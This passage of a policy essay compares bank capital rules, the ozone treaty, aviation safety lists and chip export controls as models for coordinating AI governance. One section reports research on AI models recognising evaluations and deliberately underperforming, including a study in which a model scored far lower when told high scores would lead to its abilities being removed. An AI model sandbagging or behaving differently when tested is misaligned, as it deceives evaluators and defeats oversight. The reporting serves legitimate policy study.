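In June 2007, the British mortgage lender Northern Rock received approval to use its own models to calculate how much capital it needed. Under these models, it had capital to spare, so in July it announced a 30 per cent increase in its interim dividend. In September it needed rescuing, and depositors queued to withdraw their money. Northern Rock failed because it could no longer borrow; its mortgages had not yet suffered heavy losses.

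### What banks said about the same loans

After the financial crisis, investors suspected that banks were choosing convenient risk weights. They couldn't confirm this from published accounts, because a bank with low weights might have safer assets. The Committee therefore asked banks to assess the same hypothetical holdings and published the results in three reports in 2013.

The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (July 2013) reported how 32 large banking groups had rated the same governments, banks and companies. The banks generally ranked the borrowers in the same order of risk but disagreed about how risky each one was. The report assumed that every bank had a capital ratio of 10 per cent, then replaced each bank's own risk weights for these kinds of borrower with the median across the banks. The ratios of 22 banks stayed within one percentage point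 of 10 per cent, while the lowest fell to 7.8 per cent and the highest rose to 11.8 per cent.

The banks disagreed partly for honest reasons. Governments and large companies rarely default, so the banks had few losses to learn from and often relied on judgement. Using the median estimates moved ten banks' capital ratios by more than a point. Eight of those ratios rose, so those banks' own estimates had been stricter than the median. The Committee also found that up to three-quarters of the variation in banks' actual risk weights came from differences in what they owned.

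But a comparison with the median can't reveal a bias that most banks share. For loans to companies and other banks, all but two participants' models produced lower average weights than the standard method. That may be fair, since the borrowers were mostly large and well known, but it could also happen if banks favoured estimates that saved them capital. For government debt, however, 20 banks' models gave higher weights than the standard method.

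Banks' risk estimates varied about as much for trading assets as for loans. In the first exercise, with 15 banks, one bank's capital requirement was more than twice another's for the same positions, according to Hay and Thal Larsen in *A slight oversight*. Supervisors caused part of the difference because they multiply the output of a bank's model by a safety factor, which was at least 3 but as high as 5.5 in some places. The Basel Committee's *Report on the regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets for market risk* (2013) attributed about a quarter of the variation to these multipliers, which supervisors usually kept secret.

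In December a further report from the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) covered 17 banks and more complicated positions. On the two most diversified portfolios, the standard deviation of the capital requirement was 24 to 30 per cent of the average. This time most of the variation came from the banks' own modelling choices, such as how many years of market prices to use. When the researchers held a few of these choices the same across banks, the variation in one common measure of trading risk fell by about a third.

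The Committee didn't want every bank to use the same model, because that could lead them all to sell the same assets at once and turn a fall in prices into a crash. A common measure makes banks easier to compare, but any mistake in it affects all of them.

### The leverage ratio and the output floor

Basel III added two limits on what banks can gain from low risk weights. The first, the leverage ratio, uses the crude measure that the Committee decided against in 1988. A bank's Tier 1 capital, which is mostly shareholders' money, must be at least 3 per cent of its total exposures, whatever their risk, and the largest global banks must hold more. The bank in the example above, with assets of 300, would need Tier 1 capital of at least 9 even if it held only government bonds.

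Banks cannot easily game this rule by relabelling assets, but if it were the only rule, a bank could replace its government bonds with loans to struggling builders and need no extra capital. The Committee therefore uses it alongside the weighted ratio.

The output floor limits the models directly. A bank's risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5 per cent of what the standard method would give. Suppose a bank's model gives 90 and the standard method gives 150. The floor is then 108.75, so the bank must use that figure and its required capital rises from 7.2 to 8.7. If the bank also has total assets of 300, the leverage ratio requires still more capital, at 9.

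Euromoney's *Banks breathe a little sigh of relief as Basel III is completed* reports that disagreement over the level of the floor delayed the final deal by a year. In *Finalising Basel III* (2017), the Basel Committee acknowledged that banks had an incentive to minimise their risk weights. It banned internal models for shareholdings and for operational risk, which covers losses from fraud, fines and failed systems. The new floor also replaced one that few countries applied consistently, partly because it depended on the 1988 weights, which many had abandoned. The December 2013 study had already found that one floor for complex trading positions, which used the banks' own models as inputs, varied even more than the figures it was supposed to limit.

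The output floor was in effect in around 80 per cent of member jurisdictions by October 2025, according to the Basel Committee (2025). American regulators proposed a different approach in March 2026. Mondaq's *US banking agencies propose sweeping overhaul of capital framework* reports that their plan would end the use of internal models for credit and operational risk, leaving nothing there for a floor to limit. Banks could still use internal models for trading risk, with no floor, although the 2013 studies found that results varied about as much between trading models as between loan models.

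The Federal Reserve's board approved the proposal by six votes to one. The dissenter, Michael Barr, warned that departing from the international standard on trading risk could start a race to the bottom. The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, dismisses the warning and argues that markets judge a bank's risk faster and better than regulators. Investors can judge that risk only if they know what the bank owns, and in January 2013 the Committee found that banks published too little for investors to tell whether a low risk weight meant a safe bank or a model that understated risk.

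### Weighted tonnes of ozone

The ozone negotiators had an easier job because they could count tonnes. The Montreal Protocol defines a country's consumption of CFCs as its production plus its imports minus its exports. A country that makes 100 tonnes, imports 20 and exports 50 has a consumption of 70 tonnes. Measuring actual use would have meant tracking millions of refrigerators and spray cans, whereas relatively few factories made the chemicals and customs offices already recorded trade. If every country reports correctly, imports and exports cancel out across countries, so the world total counts each tonne once.

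Countries then multiply the tonnes of each chemical by its ozone-depletion potential, which is the damage a tonne of it does to the ozone layer relative to a tonne of CFC-11. The Protocol gives CFC-12 a value of 1 and the solvent CFC-113 a value of 0.8. A country that consumes 600 tonnes of CFC-12 and 500 tonnes of CFC-113 has a weighted total of (600 × 1) + (500 × 0.8) = 1,000.

Because the original treaty put the five main CFCs into one basket, the country in this example could cut its total by 20 per cent by giving up 200 tonnes of CFC-12, 250 tonnes of CFC-113, or some of each. Suppose it costs $1,000 a tonne to replace CFC-12 and $5,000 a tonne to replace CFC-113. If the country cuts only CFC-12, it pays $200,000. If it had to cut each chemical by 20 per cent, it would give up 120 tonnes of CFC-12 and 100 tonnes of CFC-113 and pay $620,000 for the same benefit to the ozone layer. Governments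 could therefore agree on a total without agreeing on whose industry should change first.

Countries could not use cuts in halons, which are used in fire extinguishers, to avoid cuts in CFCs, because halons were in a separate basket with its own freeze. A tonne of halon 1301 does as much damage as ten tonnes of CFC-11, so in a single basket a country could have kept ten tonnes of CFCs for every tonne of that halon it gave up.

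Ozone-depletion potential is harder to game than a risk weight because it is a physical property. A tonne of CFC-12 does the same damage whoever releases it, whereas a bank can seek out the riskiest borrower in each risk-weight category. But the measure counts only damage to ozone, so HFC-134a, which replaced CFC-12 in car air conditioners, scores zero. Over a century, a tonne of HFC-134a warms the climate about 1,400 times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide. The Kigali Amendment puts HFCs in a second basket, weighted by their effect on the climate.

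### Computing power as a measure of AI

AI's closest equivalent to a weighted tonne is training compute, the number of operations (calculations) that computers perform to train a model. The European Union's threshold is 10²⁵ operations. For most language models, training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) multiplied by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data.

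DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported in December 2024 that its V3 model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold. A month later DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming. The threshold alone would have missed R1, although the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model capable enough.

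Compute has advantages as a common measure. Developers can plan for it before training starts, and American and Chinese engineers would count it the same way. A high compute threshold also exempts small firms. By mid-2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, had identified only just over 30 models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

Developers keep finding ways to do more with the same compute. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a model that needed 10²⁵ operations to train would need a third as many after one year and a twenty-seventh as many, or about 3.7 × 10²³, after three. A fixed compute threshold would then miss models as capable as the ones it was designed to cover.

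Threefold is close to the best-known estimate. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues compared models released between 2012 and 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year. Their range was 5 to 14 months, or a factor of about 5.3 to 1.8 a year. After three years, the model that once needed 10²⁵ operations could need from about 7 × 10²² to 1.7 × 10²⁴.

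Later work has done little to narrow this uncertainty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) found somewhat faster progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the gain appears only when developers train large models, and that small models have improved far more slowly than the usual estimate implies. If so, very capable models will fall below the threshold more slowly than a steady threefold rate suggests.

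Training compute also misses some kinds of improvement. Reasoning models do better when they use more computation on each answer, which doesn't count as training compute. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with less compute than GPT-4.5, a weaker model released six months earlier. A rule based only on training compute would have classed GPT-4.5 as the more dangerous of the two.

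Two rivals might disagree about whether a compute threshold is neutral. Export controls have limited the chips that Chinese developers can buy, giving them more reason to use compute efficiently. In early 2025, a threshold of 10²⁵ operations would have covered OpenAI's GPT-4 but not DeepSeek's V3. Washington might reasonably ask for a lower threshold, and Beijing might reply that it would cover smaller Chinese firms with no dangerous models.

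### Models that recognise tests

Testing what a model can do measures the danger more directly than counting the calculations used to train it. A tester might check whether the model can plan a cyberattack or help a novice make a biological weapon. The result depends on how hard the tester tries, because a model with better tools and instructions scores higher. A developer that wanted a low score could try less hard.

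The model may also behave differently in a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a human comparison group scored 0.92. But a model that can recognise a test when asked doesn't necessarily act on that knowledge.

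In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Alexander Meinke and colleagues gave models an arithmetic test and a document stating that the developer would remove some of their abilities if they scored above 50 per cent. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 34 per cent of the questions right, compared with 99 per cent when the document gave it a reason to do well. Because the researchers planted the document, the result shows that a model can underperform when given a reason to, but not how often this happens in ordinary tests.

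Anthropic reported in September 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote that it was probably being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to this suspicion, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests. A good result may therefore depend partly on the model suspecting that it is being tested.

Volkswagen exploited a similar weakness by programming diesel cars to recognise the conditions of an official emissions test and run more cleanly during it. The US Environmental Protection Agency said in 2015 that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides on the road. Investigators caught the company by measuring exhaust during normal driving. AI testers can likewise study how people use a model, but they can't wait for someone to attempt a biological attack before measuring that risk.

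### Developers' own thresholds

At a May 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and China's Zhipu AI, promised to set out the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable. Each company chooses its own thresholds, and most also judge whether their own models have reached them.

Banks' internal models are the closest precedent for AI companies' risk thresholds, but banks put their estimates into a common formula, and a supervisor has to approve the model. AI companies describe their thresholds in words, such as giving "meaningful" or "significant" help to someone who wants to build a weapon. Two companies could therefore test the same AI model and reach different conclusions without either breaking its own rules. AI companies also have less evidence to learn from than a bank lending to governments that rarely default, because no AI system has yet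 caused the kind of catastrophe that the thresholds describe.

Companies can also change their own rules when the rules become burdensome. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer had to protect a model against theft by sophisticated insiders. About a week later it applied that standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Bank regulators also face pressure to relax their rules when other countries delay theirs.

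Self-assessment sometimes produces a stricter result than the assessor would find convenient. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them, though it had not established that it did. Most of the outliers in the 2013 loan study were also stricter than the median.

The bank studies suggest that a better way to compare developers is to have several teams test the same model and see how much their results differ. The international network of AI safety institutes has begun to do this. If the pattern seen with banks holds, the teams will agree more readily on which of two models is more dangerous than on whether either exceeds a risk threshold.

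Governments could then add a rule like the output floor, requiring minimum safeguards for any model that scores above a set level on a common test, whatever its developer concludes. The test would have to be independent of the developer, since a floor built on a bank's own risk models did little to limit them. A model that recognised the test could still deliberately score below that level, so governments might keep a compute threshold as a backstop and lower it as training becomes more efficient.

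## Shutting non-participants out of markets

Limits and common measures apply only to states that accept them, and in the basic game-theory model of treaties, most states would rather stay outside. Members can change that preference by refusing to trade with non-members. For example, a government that would otherwise leave protecting the ozone layer to others may join so that it can keep selling them refrigerators.

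### The ozone treaty's trade ban

Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol bans trade in ozone-depleting chemicals between parties and non-parties. Without this ban, CFC producers could have moved their factories to countries outside the treaty and kept selling to customers inside it, a problem economists call leakage.

The 1987 wording of UNEP's *Article 4* introduced the ban in stages, and the parties tightened it in London in 1990. UNEP, the UN Environment Programme, runs the treaty's secretariat.

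| Trade with non-parties | Original text | After London |
|---|---|---|
| Imports of CFCs and halons | Ban from 1990 | Same |
| Exports of CFCs and halons | Ban from 1993, for developing countries only | Ban from 1993 for every party |
| Imports of goods containing them, such as refrigerators and spray cans | Parties to draw up a list by 1992, with a ban a year after it takes effect | Same; the ban began in May 1993 |
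| Imports of goods made with them but not containing them | Parties to decide by 1994 whether a ban is feasible | Same; in 1993 they decided that it was not |

Under the original text, developed countries could still export to non-parties after 1993. However, the treaty text in Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989), East Germany's law gazette, barred exporters from subtracting those sales when they calculated their own consumption. In the earlier example, a country's consumption was 70 tonnes after it subtracted exports of 50 tonnes. If 30 tonnes of those exports went to non-parties, its consumption would count as 100 tonnes.

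The last row of the table covers goods such as electronics. A circuit board cleaned with CFC-113 looks exactly like one cleaned with water, so customs officers had no practical way to enforce a ban.

A state could avoid the ban without joining the treaty. Under paragraph 8 of Article 4, the parties may exempt a non-party if they find that it fully complies with the treaty's limits and has reported data showing this. It must also comply with Article 4 itself, which means refusing to trade with other non-parties. New Zealand's import rules call such a state a "complying country" (New Zealand Legislation, *Ozone Layer Protection Amendment Regulations 2000*, 2000). The exemption made it harder to call the ban a punishment for not joining, since a non-party that met the same obligations could keep its trade.

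Under paragraph 9 of the amended version of UNEP's *Article 4*, states that join the original treaty but don't ratify its amendments also count as non-parties for the chemicals those amendments added. In the early 1990s the Global Atmosphere Division, a British government office, warned that a party that had not ratified the London Amendment or sent in its data by 12 May 1993 would lose its trade in the newly added chemicals. A similar ban on trade in HCFCs, which replaced CFCs in many uses, followed in 2004, and the Kigali Amendment sets one for HFCs from 2033.

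### The treaty game with a trade ban

The Ruhr University Bochum slides add a trade ban to Barrett's treaty game. In the earlier example, each unit a state spent returned b = 0.15 to each of the 20 states, so the state that spent it lost 0.85 whatever the others did. Now suppose that members don't trade with outsiders, and that each state loses g = 0.1 for every country it can no longer trade with.

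A state that joins still bears the net cost of 0.85 and loses its trade with the remaining outsiders, but it regains its trade with the members. The table shows its payoff from joining and from staying out.

| Other states already in | If it joins | If it stays out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.75 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 0.00 | 1.35 |
| 13 | 1.50 | 1.65 |
| 14 | 1.75 | 1.70 |
| 19 | 3.00 | 1.95 |

In general, a state gains by joining once the number of members exceeds [N − 1 + (1 − b)/g]/2, which here is (19 + 8.5)/2, or 13.75. Once fourteen states have joined, the fifteenth gains by joining and the sixteenth gains more, so membership grows until all 20 are in, whereas without the ban it stopped at seven. No state then wants to leave, because its payoff would fall from 3 to 1.95.

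The ban turns the problem into a coordination game with a good and a bad equilibrium. If nobody has joined, the first state to do so cuts itself off from 19 trading partners. States can avoid this by agreeing that the treaty takes effect only when 14 of them have ratified it, so that early joiners risk nothing. Barrett and Dannenberg interpret the Montreal Protocol's ratification threshold this way.

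The ban must also impose a large enough loss on states outside the agreement. If the loss per trading partner, g, were only 0.04, a state would gain from joining only once more than 20.1 others had joined, and there are only 19 others. In this example, g must be above about 0.045 for the ban to keep every state in.

Barrett and Dannenberg tested the idea in the laboratory in 2019. Players could link trade to contributions to a public good, so that contributors imposed tariffs on everyone who did not contribute. In one version, a single player's vote made the whole group play the linked game. In the other, the link took effect only if the number of votes for it passed the tipping point. Groups tried the link less often in the second version, but when they did, they were more likely to get everyone to contribute, and they did better overall.

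Outsiders may also retaliate. The economist William Nordhaus, who proposed a "climate club" with tariffs on non-members, assumed that all countries would agree in advance not to do so. Barrett and Dannenberg doubt that this promise would hold. When they allow retaliation in their model, the link is more likely to leave everyone in a prisoner's dilemma, and even when it creates a good equilibrium, countries may not reach it. The ozone treaty largely avoided this problem. CFCs made up a tiny part of world trade, the biggest traders were all members, and no government has challenged the ban under world trade rules.

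### How far the ban drove membership

The first stages of the ban, the fund for developing countries and the first commercial substitutes for CFCs all arrived within about five years, so their effects are hard to separate.

Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, used the dates on which states ratified to estimate whether one state's decision to join hastened or delayed the others'. In his model, governments decide in every period whether to join, and the benefit of membership grows with time. According to Barrett and Dannenberg, he found that early members sped up the rest because of the trade restriction, as the tipping model predicts. But diplomatic pressure on the remaining outsiders also grew as membership rose, and this could have produced a similar pattern in the dates.

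Duncan Brack's *International Trade and the Montreal Protocol* (1996) describes how South Korea first expanded its CFC production, then joined the treaty when it saw that it could lose export markets. Taiwan could not join because the UN does not recognise it as a state, but it followed the treaty's limits to protect its exports. China and India had much larger home markets and less to lose from a ban on their refrigerators, and both held out until the other parties had promised money.

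A rival explanation is that CFCs were easy to replace. Jagers and colleagues say the problem was manageable partly because reasonable substitutes existed and the benefits exceeded the costs for most countries. They say the trade rules helped by preventing leakage.

Cheap substitutes for CFCs were not readily available in 1987, however, and were partly a result of the Montreal Protocol. *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre, 2000) points out that many substitutes sold for five to ten times the price of the CFCs they replaced, so companies needed the treaty to guarantee them customers. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) found that the Protocol increased research and invention on alternatives. The trade ban also enlarged the market for substitutes by closing off countries where CFCs might have stayed cheap.

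Rabe (2026) credits the combination of trade restrictions, subsidies, and the interest of large American firms that held patents on the next generation of chemicals. I find this more convincing than any single-cause explanation. The ban mattered most to countries that exported manufactured goods, while the fund mattered most to large, poor countries that sold mainly in their home markets. The United States had enough reason to act without either.

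### Airlines and aircraft

A country can keep out airlines that it considers unsafe, even though aviation has no general trade ban. Article 33 of the Chicago Convention obliges states to recognise one another's pilot licences and airworthiness certificates, provided the issuing state's requirements at least match ICAO's minimum standards. If the requirements fall short, other states may refuse recognition, which is easy to enforce because a large aircraft can't enter a country undetected.

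In January 1990 a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed on Long Island, killing 73 people. The accident drew attention to how little American officials knew about the governments that supervised foreign airlines, and in 1992 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began to assess them. It rates a country's regulator rather than each airline. Airlines from a Category 1 country can expand their American services. If the FAA puts a country in Category 2, its airlines can keep their existing flights under closer inspection but can't add new ones. American airlines also can't use their own flight numbers to sell seats on flights run by that country's airlines.

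Mexico fell to Category 2 in May 2021. As travel recovered from the pandemic, American airlines added flights between the two countries while Mexican airlines could not. Mexico changed its aviation law and regained Category 1 in September 2023.

The European Union's air safety list goes further and bars airlines altogether. In January 2004 a charter flight operated by Flash Airlines of Egypt crashed off Sharm el-Sheikh, killing all 148 people on board, most of them French tourists. Switzerland had already banned the airline over safety problems, but the passengers had no way of knowing. The EU published its first common list in 2006. In June 2025 the list had 169 airlines, 142 of them included because regulators in 17 countries supervised them too weakly. A well-run airline can therefore lose its European routes because its government inspects badly, which gives the airline a reason to press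 the government for better inspectors.

Indonesia was penalized under both systems. The FAA downgraded it in 2007, and the EU barred all its airlines that July. It regained Category 1 in 2016, and the EU removed the last of its airlines from the list in June 2018. Indonesia overhauled its regulator during those years, which suggests that the pressure worked. It is much harder to say how many crashes the pressure prevented, because fatal accidents are too rare to compare reliably before and after a downgrade, and governments responding to one usually change several things at once.

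Finance offers better statistical evidence. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering, publicly lists countries with weak laws. Julia Morse, in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), found that listed countries were quicker to make terrorist financing a crime, in part because banks and investors treated them as risky. She measured whether countries passed laws, which is easier for them than stopping the flow of money to terrorists.

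These lists mostly let rich countries judge poorer ones, but other countries judged the United States after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. A Lion Air flight crashed into the sea off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Both times, software relying on a single faulty sensor had repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. The FAA had approved the design, and regulators elsewhere had largely relied on its judgement.

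China acted first, ordering its airlines on 11 March to stop flying their 96 MAX aircraft, while the FAA told other regulators that it still considered the model airworthy. Britain, the EU and many others closed their airspace to the MAX the next day. The United States grounded it on 13 March.

China was in a trade war with the United States at the time, so some people suspected a political motive. But governments friendly to Washington reached the same decision within about a day, and later investigations found that the FAA had left much of the safety assessment to Boeing employees. The FAA cleared a modified MAX in November 2020, and the EU followed in January 2021 after its own review. China approved the changes in December 2021, but its airlines did not resume passenger flights with the MAX until January 2023. The pandemic had reduced demand for aircraft, and relations with Washington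 were bad, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of China's delay was about safety.

The grounding of the 737 MAX cost Boeing about $20 billion, and no treaty body had to vote on it. Each country needed only control of its own airspace and the technical confidence to disagree with the FAA.

### Foreign banks

The United States applies a similar test to foreign banks. A foreign bank that wants an American branch must generally show that its home authorities supervise the entire group. The Federal Reserve also considers whether the home country's capital rules are consistent with the Basel standards. Congress introduced the supervision requirement in response to the Bank of Credit and Commerce International, which regulators closed in July 1991 after discovering large-scale fraud. The bank had operated in about 70 countries through companies in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, so no supervisor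 saw the whole of it.

In 2007 the Federal Reserve allowed China Merchants Bank to open a New York branch under a more lenient test for countries still working towards full supervision. It did not accept that a Chinese bank's home supervision met the full standard until 2012, when it approved the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China's purchase of a small American bank.

Making market access conditional on adopting a standard puts little pressure on a country whose banks the host needs. The United States has put off the final part of Basel III for years, and Britain and the EU have responded by delaying parts of their own rules. Neither has threatened to keep American banks out of London or Frankfurt.

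### Certifying countries for AI

The best-developed plan to apply these methods to AI is jurisdictional certification. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack et al., 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify that states, rather than companies, meet minimum standards for overseeing AI. The certification would resemble the FAA's ratings, but an international body would issue it. National regulators would still oversee their own developers. This matters to rivals because no foreign inspector would need to see inside an American or Chinese laboratory.

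Certified states would refuse to import goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified states. They could also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to those states. The plan could make both bans a condition of certification after some lead time. Normally, a government that cuts off a valuable trading partner bears the cost alone while everyone shares the benefit, so each government would prefer that others do it. Under this rule, a state that kept trading with outsiders would lose its own certificate. The Montreal Protocol similarly requires a complying non-party to apply the trade ban to other non-parties.

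The import ban would be hard to enforce against products designed with AI. A chatbot from an uncertified country is easy to identify, but a car or a medicine that engineers designed with its help looks like any other. Trager and colleagues propose banning goods whose supply chains "embody AI", which covers both. The ozone parties faced the same problem with circuit boards cleaned with ozone-depleting solvents, and in 1993 they gave up on banning such products. A workable AI ban would probably have to cover only AI services and products that contain a model.

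Governments can't keep out a model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that make it work. In January 2025 the Italian data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, and the company's app disappeared from Italian app stores. Anyone in Italy could still download the weights of DeepSeek's R1 model and run it outside the company's own service.

Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group could start the system and admit others later. In the treaty game, the group would have to be large enough to pass the tipping point. If the countries behind the Finnish and Norwegian call certified only each other, they would cut themselves off from the best models, while the United States and China would lose some customers. The European Union has more leverage. Its AI Act already applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU,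 wherever it is based, although the condition applies to the company, not its government.

### American controls on chips

The United States already withholds a key input, the advanced chips used to train and run AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposed the first broad controls on 7 October 2022. Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* (2022) noted that these were unilateral and that their long-term effect would depend on whether places such as Japan, Taiwan and the EU joined in. A year later, BIS extended the controls to less powerful chips. It also expanded licensing requirements to 43 countries to stop Chinese buyers from using middlemen, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*.

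In December 2024 the bureau extended its export controls to high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, and 24 types of chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration's last step, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, would have required licences for exports to most of the world. Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025) reported that the rule exempted certain allies and small orders. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

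A Chinese company that couldn't buy the chips could still rent them in a data centre abroad. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China or another restricted country. The rule can also apply to chips already installed if the data centre starts serving such customers.

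The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, 750 of them would need about 13 months to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. They could do the computation used to train DeepSeek's V3 in about four months. A company willing to wait could therefore still train a capable model below the limit, though not a frontier one.

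About 40 countries already needed licences for shipments of advanced chips, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The new rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for certain American companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rule also limits which chip designers can qualify for easier treatment. Eligibility depends on where they have their headquarters, and designers in Israel, a close American ally, do not qualify.

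The rule may not survive in its present form. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the bureau used to advise companies that its rules did not cover renting out computing power, and that the bureau had supported a bill to give it authority over such rentals.

A country outside the Montreal Protocol could end the Article 4 ban by joining or by meeting the same limits, but these controls offer China no equivalent route. Even if China adopted the strictest AI safety law in the world, its companies would still need a licence, because the rules depend on where a company is based and who owns it.

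### Leverage between two leaders

A trade ban works best when a large group faces a few outsiders. With only two states, the formula from the treaty game implies that the second state joins only if g exceeds 1 − b, that is, if the trade it would lose is worth more than the net cost of restraint.

Suppose b is 0.6, so restraint leaves a state 0.4 worse off on balance. If its rival already holds back, joining gives the state 1.2, and staying out gives it 1.6 minus the lost trade. If the trade is worth 0.3, staying out gives it 1.3, so it stays out. If the trade is worth 0.5, staying out gives it only 1.1, so it joins. The rival may not want to go first, though, because until the other state follows, it bears that 0.4 loss and loses the trade as well.

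The United States and China probably trade too little in frontier AI itself to meet this condition. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China, and Washington already restricts exports of the best chips to China, so a threat to withhold either would have little effect.

All trade between the two countries is worth far more, but a threat to stop it would be hard to believe. In April 2025 they raised tariffs on each other to 145 and 125 per cent, then cut most of the increase about a month later because both were suffering. Governments that won't bear that cost for long in a trade dispute seem unlikely to bear it over AI safety rules.

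China can also retaliate through rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and chipmaking, because it refines most of the world's supply. On 9 October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export goods in which Chinese rare earths made up more than 0.1 per cent of the value. Uses in advanced chips faced a separate licence requirement. Tom's Hardware's *China’s new rare-earth curbs target chipmaking industry in retaliation to US restrictions* compares the thresholds for that licence to the American ones. President Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff. At the end of the month, the two sides agreed to suspend several of their newest measures for a year, including these rare-earth rules and an American rule that extended export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted firms.

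Barrett and Dannenberg's warning about retaliation applies here. If the United States withheld chips to make China accept an AI agreement, China could withhold rare earths until the United States dropped the demand. The two countries would then be bargaining over how much harm each could tolerate, and AI safety would be one issue among many.

The United States could instead offer chips as a reward for joining, but it would then have to sell China the technology it has tried to deny it. BIS says the 2022 and 2023 controls were meant to restrict China's ability to buy and make advanced chips "critical for military advantage". According to Capacity Media's *US tightens chip export controls to China hitting manufacturing equipment*, Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, said the equipment controls added in 2024 would impair China's ability to produce such technology itself. A safety agreement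 would not remove that military concern, so Chinese negotiators would have good reason to doubt that the chips would keep coming after they signed.

Washington has shown some willingness to bargain over its chip export controls. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue, and in January 2026 the bureau began to consider such sales case by case. None of the conditions concerned how China regulates its AI developers. The offer may also lose value over time, because Beijing has discouraged its companies from relying on Nvidia and each improvement in Chinese chips reduces China's need for American ones.

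Chip controls have better prospects with third countries. Under the November rule, the Commerce Department will watch for governments that tolerate evasion and may restrict imports from them. Around the time the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. The United States could also ask such countries to oversee AI developers, and give those that do easier access to chips. That would come close to what Trager and colleagues propose, and Washington would not have to give up any of its lead over China.

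## Paying states to take part

A trade ban puts little pressure on a country that exports hardly any of the banned goods. China and India were in that position in 1987, and the original Montreal Protocol offered them extra time but almost no money. A developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person could postpone the cuts by ten years, and its use could grow up to that limit in the meantime. At the limit, China and India together could have used about 570,000 tonnes a year, roughly half of world use in 1986.

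Neither China nor India initially joined the Montreal Protocol. Both expected hundreds of millions of households to buy refrigerators. If they joined, they would have had to build CFC factories, scrap them early and then buy substitutes from the Western firms that had sold the CFCs. Rich countries had used about 85 per cent of the CFCs. When the parties met in London in June 1990, Maneka Gandhi, India's environment minister, argued that the countries that had done the damage should pay to repair it.

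Paying poor countries to give up CFCs made sense for the rich countries too. Suppose that giving them up costs a poor country $10 million, saves it $2 million in damage and saves other countries $50 million. Without help, the poor country would lose $8 million by acting, so it won't. If the others pay it $10 million, it gains $2 million and they gain $40 million.

The parties agreed in London to set up the Multilateral Fund, with $160 million for its first three years and up to $80 million more if other developing countries joined, by which they mainly meant China and India. The Bush administration had opposed a new fund until a few weeks before the meeting. It didn't want to face a similar bill for climate change, and it accepted the fund after negotiators added a clause stating that the arrangement was without prejudice to other environmental issues. China and India both joined within two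 years.

The London text also tied developing countries' obligations to funding. Under Article 5, their capacity to comply "will depend upon" the aid and technology they receive. A country that finds the help inadequate can notify the secretariat, and the other parties can't begin non-compliance proceedings against it until they have met to consider the complaint.

### How the Fund pays for a factory

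Developed countries contribute according to the UN's scale of assessments, which depends mainly on national income. They can provide up to a fifth of their share as direct aid to a particular country. The Fund covers "agreed incremental costs", meaning the cost of giving up a chemical beyond what a company would have spent anyway.

The current rules cover HFCs, which the Kigali Amendment limits. The Multilateral Fund (2025) caps the payment for each kilogram of HFCs that a factory stops using. For a maker of household refrigerators, the cap is $13.76, of which normally no more than $5.75 can go towards higher operating costs.

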